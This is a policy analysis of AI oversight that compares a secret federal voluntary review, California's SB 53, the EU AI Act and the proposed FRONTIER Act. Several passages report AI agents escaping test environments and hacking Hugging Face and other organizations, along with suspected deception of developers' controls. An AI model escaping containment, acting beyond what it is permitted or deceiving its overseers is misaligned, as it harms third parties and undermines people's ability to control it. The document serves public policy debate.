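There is already evidence of the danger. Mitchell cites an analysis by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which found that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13 after escaping a test environment. Nolan reports that in July the British government's testers also recorded Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol taking 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The testers had switched off some safeguards and given the models internet access.

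These incidents are good evidence for government oversight but weaker evidence for this framework. The Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's own testing, so a review of nearly finished models would probably have come too late to prevent it. The reported limits on staff access might reduce that kind of risk, but only for the 30 days.

Secrecy is the hardest part to defend. Mitchell reports two reasons for it, national security and that the document is still changing. National security is a convincing reason to keep the test itself secret, because an attacker could learn from it and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another critic of Biden's order, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test but sees none "to hide how the program works." The second reason is weak because agencies often publish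 drafts and revise them.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 release, in which a company had a model ready for the public but waited until the government agreed. It is less certain that the term describes the finished framework. The best evidence would be whether a developer faced retaliation after releasing a covered model without submitting it. Outsiders might not recognize such a case, because they don't know which models are covered.

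### Proposals to strengthen the order or scrap it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have more power even while his company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein quotes a June essay in which Amodei argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." The best argument for this view is that a voluntary review depends on the cooperation of the developers with the most to hide. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss risks if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or 30 days is too short.

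Conner would accept a temporary power to restrict a model if officials had to disclose its use, companies could go to court and Congress could override the decision. Google proposed a federally supervised, industry-backed body to check voluntary safety audits. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge instead of the "national security apparatus."

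Other critics don't want the government to have a checkpoint. The James Madison Institute argues that a "regulatory choke point" will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, however good the original intentions. It prefers that developers share models with Commerce's testing office a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. But the executive order, as written, offers something close to this, and an informal arrangement can become a checkpoint if the officials who receive the models can also threaten export controls.

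In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that an evaluation should give people a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a secret one can't. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for harm after the government had approved the model. The order doesn't address this. Like Conner, Londoño would prefer that Congress write the rules, though the two would probably disagree about what to put in them.

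### Compared with the 2023 training reports

| | 2023 training reports | 2026 voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The DPA, apparently section 705 | No statute that binds developers; companies' consent |
| Openness | Published order, thresholds and draft rule; secret answers | Published order; classified test and threshold; unpublished framework |
| Coverage | Models above a computing threshold, open or closed, and large clusters | Closed models with advanced cyber capabilities |
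| Power to delay a release | None | None in law, but a 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 |

The voluntary review affected companies' releases more than the training reports did, although the reports covered more subjects. A request without statutory backing kept GPT-5.6 from most users for nearly two weeks.

The 2023 duty was easier to challenge in court because a judge would have had a statute to interpret, though nobody challenged it. A judge would have much less to rule on with the voluntary review, because the order doesn't penalize developers for staying out and the detailed terms are secret.

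A challenger would probably have to argue that the request was a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors "advisory" notices about books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book. The publishers brought the case after a distributor complied with the notices. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked who outside the AI companies could bring a First Amendment case, and *Bantam Books* is an encouraging precedent for such a challenger.

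But a court would first have to accept that releasing or using a model is protected speech. The plaintiff would also need to show that the government caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed at that step because they couldn't tie the platforms' decisions closely enough to pressure from officials. A GPT-5.6 customer would have had better evidence, since OpenAI openly attributed the limited release to the government's request. But the broad release came only 13 days after the limited one, so the customer would probably have had the model before a judge could rule.

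## How laws written for AI compare

A president acting alone can't revoke a statute, and legislators usually have to debate it in public. Laws written for AI should therefore last longer than executive measures and have a better claim to legitimacy. So far the record is mixed, partly because legislators weakened several of these laws to get them passed.

### How long agencies and orders last

Government agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the government had terminated 62 percent of them by the end of that period. Using statistical models that estimate an agency's risk of ending in a given year from that year's conditions, he found that political turnover was one of the main causes.

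Who created an agency also seems to affect how long it lasts. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis compared 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Those created by executive action had significantly less insulation from presidential control, such as fixed terms for their leaders, than those created by Congress. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer. So agencies created by executive action probably don't last as long, in part because an agency that one president can easily control is also easy for the next one to close.

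Sharece Thrower studied executive orders in a similar way in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), using orders issued from 1937 to 2013. Thrower found that an order's survival depends on its own features and on later politics, including how far the sitting president's views are from the issuing president's. Biden's AI order fits this pattern, since Trump strongly disagreed with it and revoked it within hours of taking office. Trump's 2021 order on foreign cloud customers, which Biden kept and extended, also fits.

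These studies give a reasonable starting guess about AI measures, but they can't show how much the legal form itself matters, because presidents often act alone on subjects where Congress is divided, and a policy on such a subject might not last long in any form. The studies also measure whether an agency or order still exists, not whether anyone reads the reports it collects. Even survival can be hard to judge. Commerce's AI testing office, for example, could be counted as either terminated or renamed. Biden's officials set it up as the AI Safety Institute, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Secretary Lutnick created the current Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

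### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems, as Tran noted in *Governing Frontier AI* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

The law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must:

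- Publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights, and then follow it.
- Publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.
- Regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
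- Report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. Only the state attorney general can sue developers for violating their duties under the law, for up to $1 million per violation.

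The duty to follow the published framework is the strongest part of the law. SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a released model can be, but a developer that sets its own limit and then ignores it can face a penalty. Because the framework is public, outsiders can check whether the developer follows it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nobody outside the government could have based such an accusation on a confidential report under section 705. However, a developer can avoid trouble by writing a vaguer framework.

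California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet, and its biggest case against a developer seems to rest on older law. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the complaint without mentioning SB 53.

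One possible reason is SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack apparently hurt nobody. The attack could still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but that would be harder to prove. Johnson also quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information." California has the country's first frontier-AI law, but its attorney general was still arguing with a developer about what had happened four months earlier.

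### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended version resembles SB 53 and applies from January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which goes further by requiring outside evaluations.

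The EU's AI Act covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk," a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The 50,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would reach the EU threshold in about six days. The European Commission can also put smaller models in this category.

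| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data; developers that sign a voluntary code may also publish summaries of their safety plans |
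| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines by severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws differ most in their penalties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, while California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach that amount.

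The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2, 2026. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the broadest AI law in the world does not apply to the kind of testing in which 2026's worst incidents happened.

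### One training run under two laws

To compare section 705 with SB 53, suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model on 50,000 H100s from March 1 to April 30. At 40 percent efficiency, the chips perform 1.98 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 1.04 × 10²⁶ over the 61 days, just over both thresholds. In May, the company's testers find that the model gives amateurs some help with a step in making a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards and releases the model on July 1. The table assumes that BIS had put its 2024 proposal into effect.

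| Date | Section 705, under BIS's proposed rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | The company reports the planned run, then has 30 days to answer BIS's questions about training, security and tests | No report; its safety framework is already on its website |
| March and April | It reports again on April 15 | No notice that training has begun |
| May and June | The test results can wait for the next round of questions | If staff are using the model, the next summary to the state covers any catastrophic risk from that use |
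| July 1 | No duty tied to release | It publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments |
| July 15 and after | It reports again, and BIS gets its answers by mid-August at the earliest if the company uses its full 30 days | It reports any critical incident within 15 days |

BIS would have known about the training run six weeks before it started, while California might not have known until the model came out. But the final test results, which matter most for safety, could have reached BIS six weeks after the model's public release. BIS might have asked for them sooner, since the proposal allowed extra questions, but the schedule didn't require it to.

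SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the results on the day it releases the model, although the company can remove details to protect trade secrets or security. Neither SB 53 nor Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would have required the company to wait for approval. But if the company's framework had promised not to release a model that gave this kind of help without certain safeguards, releasing it without them would have been illegal under SB 53, while Section 705 has no similar rule.

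The two rules would work well together, and European law takes roughly this approach. A developer that plans to sell in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, even if training hasn't started. It must also keep technical documents ready for regulators and publish some information.

### How statutes lose strength

Much of the weakening happens before a law passes. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS observes that the versions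 that became law were the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do. Such laws are likely to last because few companies have much reason to fight them, but they may change little for the same reason.

Legislatures can also weaken laws after passing them. The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect a few days before then and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. Unlike Trump's revocation of Biden's order, the delay had to go through the EU's legislature, but it still changed the timetable at the last moment for companies that had prepared for the original date.

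In the United States, the main threat to state laws has come from Washington. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, Trump tried another way, with an executive order on state AI laws. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, list what it told officials to do:

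- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how its law against deceptive practices applies to AI output, including whether it overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs."
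- White House advisers were to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

Trump was therefore using existing authorities to attack AI-specific statutes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depended on whether courts, agencies or Congress would go along. So far the order seems to have had little effect on frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the next year. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a federal law that would override burdensome state ones, but Congress has not passed such a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still counts all three states' laws as enacted, and no court appears to have struck any of them down.

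The order may also have had less visible effects, such as leading a state that depends on federal broadband money to drop a bill without saying why. California legislators, at least, kept passing AI bills. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while the new laws create systems that a later, stricter rule could use.

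A statute's computing threshold can also go out of date, for example if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. A president could quickly change a threshold set under the Defense Production Act, while California's legislature would have to amend its law.

### What borrowed powers do better

The best argument for using existing authorities is speed. BIS sent its first AI survey 88 days after Biden signed his order, and in June 2026 Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, by which time several generations of models had come out.

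The need for secrecy is hardly a reason to avoid legislation. A developer's security plans or the details of a dangerous test shouldn't be public, and section 705 protects them. But SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish and exempts their reports to the state from public-records requests. Legislators can decide which parts need to be secret and require the rest to be published.

The third argument is that officials can try something out before Congress makes it permanent. There is some evidence for this. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state bills to Biden's order, and the main federal bill of 2026 also uses 10²⁶. Legislators copied Biden's interim number, but they could not learn much about how the trial went, because BIS never published even a summary of the companies' reports.

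### Does executive action let Congress off?

Critics of using existing laws to oversee AI often worry that it takes pressure off Congress to pass new ones. If a president seems to be dealing with AI, members of Congress can avoid a hard vote. The history of export controls offers some support for this worry, since Congress left them to run on emergency powers for 17 years. But Congress was also gridlocked over the export-control law before it lapsed, so the emergency powers may have been more a result of the delay than its cause.

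The training-report requirement for AI began in October 2023 and ended in January 2025, which allows a rough test of whether it kept Congress from legislating. Congress passed no law on frontier models while the requirement was in force. Late in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but the bill expired when that Congress ended. If the requirement had been holding Congress back, ending it should have made a law more likely, but Congress still had not passed one more than 22 months later.

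Congress became more active, however. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 had cleared committee by mid-September. None had reached the House floor. The increase coincided with much more capable models and the summer's hacking incidents, which explain it better than the end of a little-known reporting duty does.

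The evidence from September 2026 is more suggestive. That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and on September 29 the White House announced its voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Lau and colleagues describe an administration that favored self-policing over new regulation. The accord gave opponents of legislation something to cite, but many of them would probably have opposed the bills anyway.

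Executive action can also provoke legislation. Representative Obernolte was among the House members who questioned Lutnick about the June order against Anthropic, and a month later he introduced a bill that would limit such orders. Howell and Lewis found that the ease of passing legislation helps predict how many agencies the executive creates, and concluded that a Congress that struggles to act leaves presidents more room to act alone. This suggests that congressional inaction leads to executive action, while critics worry about the reverse. The claim that executive action delays AI legislation is plausible but unproven, and Congress's own divisions seem to matter more.

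### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revision of their June draft, on July 23, 2026. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three levels of duty, each including the ones before it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
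| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted version |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Give a government-licensed reviewer continuing access to unredacted records |

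The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill counts later modifications toward the computing threshold, which settles a question BIS's 2024 proposal left open. Unlike SB 53, it also counts loss of control as an incident even if no one is killed or injured, at least according to the summary. Officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so apparently only Congress could do that.

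The bill would also create an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. It would have changed the June dispute considerably.

| | June 2026 order against Anthropic | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Length | Until further notice; ended after 18 days | 45 days on a preliminary finding; 90 days on a final one, renewable only with a fresh finding |
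| Reasons | In an unpublished letter, without much explanation | The order must state its basis and what would end it |
| Hearing | None | An expedited hearing where Commerce has to justify the order |
| Courts | Very limited review | Review in the federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Congress | Members had to ask for details | Receives every order |

Under the bill, Commerce could still have shut the model off for all 18 days on a preliminary finding. The bill mainly adds an end date and an opponent's right to reply. Commerce would also have had to argue that the Amazon jailbreak created a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That would have been difficult on the public evidence.

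According to the summary, this would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a response to the June order, but Lutnick gave a different reason in June, and the bill would apparently leave him free to give it again. The clause also doesn't clearly prevent de facto licensing, since an official who only asks a company to wait hasn't issued an order.

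Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is one of several groups that want changes to the bill. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. The sponsors' summary identifies the state laws in question as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the new bill passed and a later administration neglected it, there might be no state law to fall back on.

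The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the reports and sue developers themselves. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says the same idea in the June draft means "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." State enforcement would help if federal prosecutors lost interest, but not if the Commerce Department never wrote the rules or licensed the reviewers.

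That risk is real because the bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this office rests on one line in the definitions, which has the Commerce Secretary appoint the official. The office would have little of the insulation that helped agencies survive in Lewis's data. A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department by statute, which would at least put the government's testing work in a more secure office.

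### The other bills, and where they stand

Other proposals would give officials more direct control over dangerous systems. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that could cause "catastrophic harm," as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. Congress couldn't simply pass it alongside the FRONTIER Act as written, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce's emergency order the only federal way to respond to an imminent catastrophe. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects to all such proposals on practical grounds, because officials need to know in advance what evidence should trigger a shutdown and whether the procedure works.

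Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued that the list of traits would make some current AI illegal. Because the bill would forbid the most advanced systems, it would leave officials less to review than the FRONTIER Act would. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

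That month, Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer also released an outline of another bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a September letter, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits, warning that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The same day, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to advance AI bills that committees had already approved (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

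None of these bills had become law by December 5, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
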